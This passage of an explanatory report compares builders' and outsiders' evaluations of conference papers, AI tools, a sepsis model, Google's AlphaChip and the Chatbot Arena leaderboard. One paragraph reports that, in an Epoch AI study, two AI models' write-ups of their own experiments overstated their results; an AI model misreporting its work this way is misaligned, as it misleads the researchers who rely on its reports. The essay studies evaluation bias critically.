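If the ranking is correct, the adjustment can never increase the total squared error. Suppose the second and third papers really deserved 5 and 6. The reviewers' scores of 7 and 4 were each off by 2, for a total squared error of 8, while the adjusted scores are each off by 0.5, for a total of 0.5. If the author's ranking is wrong and the papers deserved 7 and 4, the adjustment raises the total squared error from 0 to 4.5.

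To test the mechanism on the 2023 data, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score using the authors' rankings, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other reviews. The version that averaged the adjustments from all co-authors who provided rankings cut the squared error by 23%, from 2.57 to 1.97.

Even random rankings can produce some of that improvement. Suppose two papers are equally good, each has one noisy review, and the author ranks them by tossing a coin. Half the time the ranking agrees with the scores, and they stay the same. The other half, the mechanism averages the scores, which cancels some of the noise. Overall, this reduces the expected squared error by a quarter. The effect is weaker when the papers differ in quality, and the measured 23% understates the real improvement because the comparison reviews are noisy too. Random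 rankings would therefore probably reproduce only part of the gain. The difference in acceptance rates is better evidence that authors know something about their papers' quality, since random rankings would not produce it.

The comparison also measures closeness to other reviewers' opinions. If reviewers as a group undervalue some kind of work, a ranking that correctly placed it higher would count as an error.

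### When honesty pays

In 2023 authors had nothing to gain by misreporting their rankings, but they may if rankings influence decisions. Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania, who invented the mechanism, proved in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* that honest ranking is an author's best strategy under three conditions. The author must know the true order, though a version of the result covers partial knowledge. The noise in the reviews must follow the same pattern for every paper. The author's benefit must be a sum over papers of a convex function of the adjusted scores, meaning that each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the point before it.

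The last condition is there because a false ranking tends to make the mechanism average scores that should have stayed apart. Suppose an author expects two papers to score 8 and 5. An honest ranking leaves those scores unchanged, while the reverse ranking turns both into 6.5. If the author's benefit from each paper is the square of its score, the honest ranking gives a total of 64 + 25 = 89 and the false one gives 42.25 × 2 = 84.5.

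If the conference instead accepts every paper with a score of at least 6, the author can get both papers accepted by lying but only one by being honest. The benefit function is no longer convex, because points above the threshold bring no further benefit. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, looked for this problem in past conference data. They found that the probability of winning a best paper award rose at an increasing rate with the score, as the theorem requires, but the probability of acceptance levelled off. They also proved that if each author may nominate only one paper for an award, honesty is optimal as long as a higher score never reduces the author's benefit.

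The theory therefore gives more support to using self-rankings for awards than for acceptance. It also gives a reason to ask authors for no more than a ranking. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* shows that, among the mechanisms it considers, only those based on pairwise comparisons of an author's papers can get authors to answer truthfully. In the 2023 survey, 59.4% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted, but a sizeable minority, about 40%, did not.

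### Whether the favourites became more influential

Review scores are a poor measure of a paper's importance, which takes longer to emerge. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, counted citations to the 2023 papers from July 2023 to November 2024. After dropping papers they couldn't match reliably, they had 797 authors and 1,527 papers. Papers that authors ranked first received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. The ratio was also about two among accepted papers alone and among rejected papers alone.

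A few highly cited papers account for much of the citation gap between the papers that authors ranked first and those they ranked last. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for those ranked first and 6 for those ranked last. Among rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2. Authors were modestly able to tell their ordinary papers apart and better at identifying those that might become highly cited.

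Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. Su and colleagues note that only 14 of the 22 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions, and that ICML accepted only 15. But the margin over review scores is just three papers, and the comparison with acceptance is biased towards the rankings. An author with two papers must rank one first, so chance alone would put about half of the highly cited papers first, or more where several co-authors gave rankings. ICML accepted only about a third of the ranked papers, yet these included 15 of the 22. However, acceptance brings attention, which may have led to some of those citations.

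One paper could also account for the finding that, among accepted papers, self-rankings predict citations better than reviews do. The average gap between an author's first-ranked and last-ranked accepted papers was 13.5 citations, compared with 7.9 between the papers with the highest and lowest final scores. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was ranked first by its authors but scored lower than their other submissions. With 280 authors in the comparison, moving that paper from the low-scoring to the high-scoring group would increase the reviewers' gap by up to seven citations and erase the difference. The result for rejected papers is more solid because no single paper could explain the difference between a gap of 6.1 citations for self-rankings and 0.8 for final scores.

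Authors may promote their favourites, in which case the ranking would predict how much they will publicise each paper and not its merit. Su and colleagues checked several versions of this explanation. Authors posted their favourites online only four days earlier on average than their lowest-ranked papers. Excluding self-citations did not remove the pattern. Favourites were also already ahead in citations in the first two months after the conference opened, too soon for publicity at the conference to have led to many new papers citing them.

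None of these checks rules out promotion before the conference. Authors ranked their papers in January and February 2023 and posted them online, on average, in early March. The citation count began in late July, so authors had more than four months to promote their papers through talks, social media posts and emails to colleagues. The favourites also gained more than twice as many stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but promotion would increase stars too.

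Authors may also have relied on other people's opinions. More than a quarter of the submissions were already online before the deadline, so some authors knew how readers had reacted. Others were resubmitting papers that a different conference had rejected. If that knowledge shaped the rankings, the data can't separate the authors' own insight from earlier outside opinions. The rankings could still be useful to a conference, but they would be weaker evidence that authors have special insight into the importance of their own work.

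Most of the research on the mechanism is itself a kind of first-party evaluation, because Su invented the mechanism and helped write the 2023 experiment, the citation study and the work on awards. Su and colleagues have released the code for the 2023 experiment and advise against using the adjusted scores to decide acceptance, which is more cautious than one would expect from people promoting the mechanism. The NeurIPS survey, run by a largely different group with no stake in the mechanism, also found that authors' rankings beat chance. But Rastogi and colleagues drew a less favourable conclusion from it, arguing that co-authors disagree too often for their rankings to be treated as a gold standard.

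### ICML 2026 and the objections to it

In 2026, ICML began using authors' rankings of their own papers in its review process. Su and Su describe this cautious version in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*. Before rebuttal, the conference uses the rankings to adjust the review scores, then sorts papers into a few groups by how much their scores changed. It tells the area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, each paper's group. The area chairs can then recruit another reviewer or re-examine the existing reviews. They don't learn whether the author rated the paper above or below the reviewers, so they can't simply defer to the author.

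The policy averages the adjustments from all co-authors who submit a ranking, because averaging reduced error the most in the earlier studies. But Su and colleagues had noted that simple averaging does not generally preserve the guarantee of truthfulness, whereas two less accurate methods do under certain conditions. ICML chose the method that was most accurate when authors had no reason to lie over methods that offer some protection against lying. That may be reasonable when the only consequence is extra scrutiny, but it would be harder to defend if the scores decided acceptance.

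Several statisticians and computer scientists published comments on the 2023 experiment. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, objected that the proof treats ranking as a one-off event, while real authors submit every year and could learn which false rankings benefit them. They also found it unfair that authors with many papers benefit most and those with one paper not at all. They proposed using the rankings implied by each reviewer's scores instead. In their simulations, this usually reduced error more than authors' rankings did, even though the simulated authors ranked their papers perfectly. Combining the two usually worked best. But the simulated reviewers fit the proposed method's assumptions exactly, and the method did slightly worse than plain averages when reviewers had no personal bias.

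Other commentators worried that authors would favour papers on which they were first author, or that professors would favour a graduating student's work. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept in *Rejoinder* that the theorem does not cover such motives. On fairness, they reply that 77% of the 2023 papers had at least one co-author with several submissions, so the mechanism would cover most papers even though only 24% of authors could submit a ranking. Splitting long rankings into shorter ones by topic would spread the benefit more evenly and still reduce squared error by about 21%.

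They agree that only an experiment with real consequences can settle the question of gaming. ICML 2026 was the first conference to host one. It received 24,661 submissions and accepted 26.6% of them, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). In May 2026, Su and colleagues said that the randomised experiment was under way and that they expected to report findings later in the year. Until those results arrive, the evidence that authors rank their papers informatively comes from settings in which the ranking had no consequences.

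### Order and level

The conference studies suggest that authors' rankings of their own papers are somewhat informative, but that authors greatly overrate their papers' chances of acceptance. A plausible reason is that an author who overrates all their papers by a similar amount can still rank them correctly. Estimating the chance of acceptance also requires knowing how good other people's papers are and how harsh the reviewers are, and authors see little of either.

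If this holds for AI companies, engineers who say their new model is better than their last one deserve more trust than engineers who say it is the best in the world. The evidence for extending the finding this way is weak, because a company has a strong commercial reason to say that each model improves on the last, while the authors who ranked their own papers had no comparable reason to prefer one of them. Buyers also mostly want to compare a model with its rivals, and neither survey asked authors to rank their work against anyone else's.

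### Developers' sense of their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) compared developers' judgement with the time they took to complete tasks, a less debatable measure of merit than acceptance or citations. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the work they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI.

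Experts who had not taken part made less accurate forecasts than the programmers. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%. Relying on independent experts would not have helped here. Random assignment and a record of the time revealed the mistake.

The finding about speed is now out of date. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the new figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Later tools may well have made the programmers' original belief true, but in the first trial the programmers badly misjudged their own experience just after finishing the work.

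Unreliable self-assessment is a problem for AI companies that use staff surveys as evidence about safety. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had to address whether the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, which would have triggered stricter safeguards. The company surveyed 16 employees, who estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. The employees' jobs differ, but METR's trial gives reason to doubt that such estimates measure output.

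Five of the 16 first gave answers suggesting that the model could already replace a researcher or soon would. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 held that view. Some of the five may well have misread the question. But the company followed up only the answers that supported stricter safeguards, so anyone who had wrongly answered "no" had no chance to reconsider. Questioning all 16 again, or having an outsider do it without knowing their first answers, would have removed this bias with little extra work.

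AI models now write some research reports, and these can also overstate results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. A laboratory that lets models run experiments and draft the conclusions therefore has to check the drafts against the raw results, because the drafts can exaggerate even before anyone with a career or financial stake has read them.

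## Studies in which builders and outsiders tested the same system

Unlike most authors in the conference surveys, builders of a commercial tool have a product to sell. The most direct way to see whether this affects their results is to compare their tests of the tool with tests by outsiders. Researchers in psychology and medicine have long collected such comparisons.

### Violence-risk tools and drug trials

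Psychiatrists, courts and prisons use structured checklists to estimate whether someone will commit a violent offence. The designers of these tools can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, and some also publish studies of how well their tools work. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) collected 83 studies of nine common tools, covering 104 samples and 30,165 people. They compared the studies that a designer had helped write with the rest.

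They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the tool flagged a person who later offended, divided by the odds that it flagged a person who did not. A useless tool scores 1. Designers' studies averaged 6.22, about twice the average of 3.08 in independent studies. If a tool flags half of the people who do not later offend, it flags 86% of those who do at a ratio of 6.22, and 75% at a ratio of 3.08. The gap looks smaller as percentages, but it matters when the result can decide whether someone stays locked up.

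The finding is fragile. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Singh and colleagues counted only people at high risk as flagged, rather than those at moderate or high risk as in the main analysis. The two groups also studied different tools. Of the 92 independent samples, 21 used a checklist that its designer had intended to measure personality, and none of the designers' samples did. Half of the designers' samples used tools that leave the final rating to a clinician, compared with 28% of the independent ones, and those tools also performed better in the independent samples. Designers still reported higher ratios within each type of tool (5.38 against 2.56 for tools that calculate a score, 8.60 against 5.07 for those that rely on a clinician), but neither difference was statistically significant.

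Designers may leave poor results unpublished, which would be bias. They may also train the raters better, or apply the tool to the kind of people they built it for. If so, the tool does work better when its designers use it, but a hospital that buys it still shouldn't expect the published accuracy. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training explained the gap, but training was reported for only 37 of the samples.

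Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether the effect existed. One found it for three tools. Designers of two of those tools then re-analysed the evidence and found no difference, as did a thesis supervised by designers of other tools. The re-analysis used some better methods than the review it answered, including a search for unpublished studies, but its conclusion also favoured its own authors. A designer or translator of the tool was an author of 25 of the original studies. None of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures.

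Medicine has far more data. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, published a review of industry sponsorship by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that the 2012 version combined 48 studies and found industry-funded trials 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 other trials favoured a treatment, 66 out of 100 industry-funded trials would. The 2017 update drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes its results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

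These trials mostly tested different treatments, so companies may have had better drugs or compared them with weaker alternatives. The 2012 review found no difference between the two groups in the usual ratings of a trial's risk of bias, so checking only whether a trial was properly conducted would not have revealed the pattern. One explanation the review found was that some reports of industry-funded trials contained conclusions the data didn't support. The effect is also less consistent in some fields, such as surgery, where five of 11 studies found it.

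### A hospital model that predicts sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The software company Epic Systems sells hospitals a model that updates its estimate of each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Epic built and validated the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so random guessing would get 0.5.

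*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined in the study, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from what each side counted as a correct prediction. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports the explanation of Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors (he was not an author of the violence-risk review). Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team applied a harder test, using a definition closer to the one US health agencies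 use and ignoring any alert that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

When a later Michigan study used only data from before doctors had ordered tests or treatment, the model did about as well as a coin toss. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the researchers suspected some of the model's inputs reflected what doctors already believed. A model that relies on signs of a doctor's concern can score well without giving the doctor any new information.

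However, 0.63 isn't the model's true accuracy either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The highest matches the top of Epic's range. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

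Epic replaced the model in August 2022. It adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, switched to a different type of model and let each hospital adjust it using its own records. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, the company said it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, so it is unclear how much credit the outsiders deserve.

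This time, testing supported the developer's figures. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. On the same data, the old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84, below the new one at every site. Wong was also the lead author in 2021.

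Hospitals still learned things from the outside test that the AUC had not shown. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case that would develop within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold needed was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or get too many false alarms. On Epic's advice, the study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model can't reliably flag such patients.

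Wong and colleagues note that their method may have made the model look more accurate than it was. They identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and the model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders. The effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the hospitals introduced the new version. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

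### Rivals that nobody tuned

Machine learning researchers usually show that a new method is good by comparing it with older ones. Each method has settings, such as how fast the model learns, and the inventors have more reason to tune them carefully for their own method than for the older ones.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies across settings with a standard deviation of two points. A team that tries 50 settings for its own method and one for the rival will, on average, report a lead of 4.5 points. Unlike a lucky test score, this lead will persist on new questions because the better settings really do improve accuracy, and it will disappear only when someone tunes the rival just as hard.

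In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) used an automatic search to tune several language model designs. They found that the LSTM, which dates from the 1990s, outperformed newer designs meant to improve on it. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined methods for judging how similar two images are. Papers from the previous four years had often reported more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. When Musgrave and colleagues compared the methods under equal conditions, they found that the improvements were marginal at best.

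People who publish such re-tests also have something to gain, since finding that years of progress were an illusion is more exciting than finding that the published figures are about right. Studies that confirm the original claims may go unwritten. The two papers therefore show that neglected rival methods can account for most of a reported gain, but not how often this happens. Whether rival methods were neglected is also central to a dispute over a Google system that designs computer chips. The latest outside test of that system dates from 2025.

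### Google's chip-placement system

A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as pieces of memory, and up to millions of tiny standard cells. Engineers have to decide where the macros go before they can wire everything together, and a bad layout makes the chip slower or makes it use more power. In 2021 a Google team reported in *Nature* that its AI method could take under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

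AlphaChip learns by trial and error. It places the macros one at a time on a grid, and a simpler program then fits clusters of standard cells around them. Full wiring takes too long to repeat after every attempt, so AlphaChip learns from an estimate called the proxy cost:

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

The weights come from the later outside test, and each term is on its own scale. A lower cost gives a higher reward. Google also pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 blocks from its own AI chips, known as TPUs, so that the system could apply what it learned to new designs.

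Some of the first critics worked at Google, where they wrote a paper arguing that simulated annealing, a decades-old method, did better. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. Google declined to publish the paper and dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, the engineer behind it, who sued, alleging that Google had misrepresented the research. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who were part of the *Nature* team, write that an internal committee found that the critics' experiments did not support their claims, and that Chatterjee told a company investigator he had no evidence for his suspicion of fraud. The lawsuit alleges that people who reported to Dean chaired that committee. These accounts explain why outsiders wanted to run their own test, but they don't show which method makes better chips.

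In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, published a re-implementation of Google's system that performed worse than human designers using standard tools, according to The Register (2023). One of the team's leaders, Andrew Kahng, had reviewed the original paper for *Nature* and written a commentary praising it. That September, the journal warned readers that it was investigating the paper's performance claims, and it retracted the commentary because Kahng had changed his assessment, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

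*Nature* removed its warning a year later and published an addendum by the Google team. Goldie and colleagues quote a message from an editor saying there was "little that actually needs correcting". The decision means that the journal found no reason to withdraw the paper, but the editors published no results to show that they had rerun the method.

Goldie and colleagues objected that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, and compared this to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the team had used 26 parallel processes to gather experience instead of 512 and eight graphics processors instead of 16, had stopped training too early, and had used designs for older manufacturing processes. On pre-training, the San Diego team had already said in a 2023 statement, quoted by Communications of the ACM, that Google had released neither the pre-training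 code nor the 20 TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues reply that their code always allowed pre-training, because this just means running the code on several designs. Even if so, outsiders didn't have Google's designs to run it on.

Google released a pre-trained version in August 2024, and the San Diego team tested it. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), substantially revised by late 2025, addresses most of the objections.

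| Google's objection | What the new test did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used Google's own pre-trained version | Whether more or different pre-training would help |
| Too little computing power | Used 256 processes and eight graphics processors | Whether Google's full set-up would give better layouts as well as faster ones |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the suggested length of training | Why some runs without pre-training still failed |
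| Outdated designs | Added designs for a 7-nanometre process | How the methods compare on Google's private designs |

The new results show that pre-training matters a great deal on large designs, so Google was right that the first test had left out something important. On a large design called BlackParrot, in the oldest of the three processes tested, the pre-trained version needed 31% less wire than the version that started from scratch. On two other large designs, only the pre-trained version produced a usable result.

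Even so, annealing produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained version in seven of nine combinations of design and manufacturing process, and a commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wiring of all the methods in eight. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. On BlackParrot, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours by the team's accounting, while annealing used about 900 and Cadence's program fewer than three.

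AlphaChip did better on timing, which determines how fast a chip can run. In the team's results table, it beat annealing on total timing delay in five of the nine cases. But timing results are very noisy. When Cheng and colleagues repeated one experiment nine times without pre-training, total delay varied almost sixfold, while wire length varied by only a few per cent. A five-to-four split in single runs is therefore almost no evidence of which method gives better timing. The difference in wire length is much more reliable. In repeated runs on that design, annealing averaged 11% less wire than AlphaChip without pre-training.

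Competing programs also need to be chosen with care, because the San Diego team improved its annealing program after 2023. The program's parallel searches now stop at intervals to copy the best layouts found so far, a method from 1994. Goldie and colleagues had also objected that a commercial program released after their paper might use ideas from it. Cheng and colleagues checked this by running Cadence's older version 19.1 on one design. Its layout still used 13% less wire than the one from the pre-trained AlphaChip.

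The outsiders' new results supported Google on one point. Their first study had suggested that a rough starting layout made by commercial software shortened AlphaChip's wiring by up to 10%. In the newer test, removing that information made no clear difference. Goldie and colleagues had found the same on a TPU block.

Google also has evidence that outsiders can't check. In May 2020 the company ran a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final quality, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. If AlphaChip and the first program had been equally good, AlphaChip would have won at least 13 of the 17 untied comparisons by chance about 2.5% of the time. The blinding protected the ranking from favouritism, but it couldn't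 ensure that Google's engineers had set up the rival programs as skilfully as their own. According to Goldie and colleagues, the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons.

Google has also used AlphaChip layouts in real products, including 25 in the Trillium generation of TPUs. Goldie and colleagues argue that the company would never weaken a multibillion-dollar chip project to protect a research paper. The use of these layouts in products is good evidence that they are fit to manufacture, and probably that Google's chip designers find the method useful. It does not show that annealing or a commercial program would have done worse on the same blocks.

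Nearly everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, an academic program that the *Nature* paper reported beating. Igor Markov, who published a long critique in 2024, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. He had also co-authored the unpublished Google paper that his critique relied on. The critique's publisher has since attached a notice that it is investigating the article's disclosures. Cheng and colleagues have made their scripts and results public, so a reader with the necessary licences can rerun most of their work. That makes their conflict of interest less worrying than Google's.

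As of 2026, the *Nature* paper has not been retracted, and no independent team has published a peer-reviewed replication of its main claim. The evidence on public designs now favours the critics, because the version of AlphaChip that Google released generally does worse than good older methods and uses far more computing power. The question remains open for Google's private TPU blocks. Google could settle it by releasing a few retired blocks and letting each method's own experts submit layouts.

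### When the outsiders got the test wrong

Outsiders make mistakes too, as a much-discussed test by Apple illustrates. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. They used puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, and near that point the models began to write less reasoning even as the puzzles got harder. The Apple team concluded that the models had fundamental limits.

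One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Apple asked the models to list every move. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs require 1,023 moves and 20 require more than a million. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that lists the AI model Claude Opus as first author, objected that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits. When asked for a short program to generate the moves, models succeeded on a size that Apple had counted as a failure.

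The reply also found a plain error. In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With three seats in the boat and six or more pairs, the puzzle has no solution. Apple had tested such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes of its own. Its point about output limits explains only part of the Hanoi result, because the models started to fail on puzzles whose solutions would have fit easily. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) reran both puzzles more carefully. Models still had trouble with Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes just 255 moves, even when they could solve the puzzle in stages. But they could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

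Apple competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, but its use of impossible puzzles looks more like carelessness than bias. An ordinary search program would have shown that the crossing with six pairs and a three-seat boat had no solution. A builder who could see the failed answers would have had every reason to look for such an error, but Apple had less reason to question a result that supported its argument.

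## Records of leaderboards and published benchmark scores

Leaderboards and databases hold scores for thousands of systems, so they can reveal reporting habits that a paired test, which usually covers one or two, would miss. The best-known study of this kind, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. It drew on about two million votes and covered 243 models from 42 providers.

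### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry method, which is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model *i* a strength *π*ᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ).

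The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a ten-point lead means winning only about 51%.

The method can compare two models that were never matched directly by using their shared opponents. This works only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, the kinds of questions stay roughly the same, and a chain of shared opponents connects every model to every other.

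The mix of questions on the site has changed considerably, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Models that the site retired early were never tested on the newer mix. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking. But the simulated models had very uneven skills (one beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the simulation shows that early retirement can change rankings, but not how much it does so on the real site.

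### Private tests before a launch

The paper's most serious finding concerns the first condition, fair sampling. Some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model under code names, and the site published a score only for the variant they released. To count the variants, the researchers collected votes from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and ten to Google, and another 16 to Meta on a separate image leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

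These counts are approximate, because models sometimes give the wrong answer about who made them. Meta was also about to release its Llama 4 models, so a longer study might have made Meta look less exceptional.

The rating method treats a model's votes as a fair sample. If a company tests 27 variants and releases the one with the highest rating, that rating partly reflects luck. The size of the effect is disputed, and the paper's own estimates are inconsistent. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while its description of the simulation gives about 50 points from testing 20.

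In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators objected to the simulation. (Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now called Arena.) They wrote that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

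A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. After 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points. The best of 50 equally good variants would then score about 14 points too high on average, or somewhat less after accounting for ties. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%.

The two sides are partly measuring different things, though. The operators' 11 points come from luck alone, but the variants in the paper's simulation differ in strength, so some of the gain comes from finding a better model. LMArena considers that a benefit because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a fair argument if the variant voters prefer is also the most useful. But if the variants differ mainly in tone, length and layout, the company will have found the one that best suits the site's visitors, and new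 votes won't remove that advantage because the visitors really do prefer it.

The researchers also tested the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. If those margins are conventional 95% intervals, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. This supports both sides, because the gap was not unusual, yet chance was enough to move a model past four competitors.

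In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the higher-scoring version was probably better at winning votes.

### Who gets the data

Each comparison also gives companies a sample of what visitors ask, which they can use for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Another 41 models that were more fully open shared 8.9%.

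LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the paper of understating it. The paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total but disagree about whether the distribution is fair. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and the biggest companies often have several of those models.

To test how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. The copy trained without Arena data beat a Llama model on 23.5% of the questions in ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. With 30% Arena data the model won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

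The paper describes this as a relative gain of up to 112%. LMArena correctly pointed out that an AI model, not human voters, judged the answers, so the figure doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a company can make its model much better at answering the kind of question Arena users ask without adding to the model's knowledge.

### The critics' stake and the new rules

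*The Leaderboard Illusion* lists three corresponding authors, all of whom worked at Cohere Labs. Its parent company, Cohere, competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI and had its own models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and says the study began after the team noticed that one of its models was appearing less often than competitors' models. LMArena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The paper counts four on the main leaderboard, all submitted for the study, but LMArena's figure includes models that process images.

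The operators have a financial stake too. Companies that Arena ranks pay it for private evaluations, according to Sacra's investor research, *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*.

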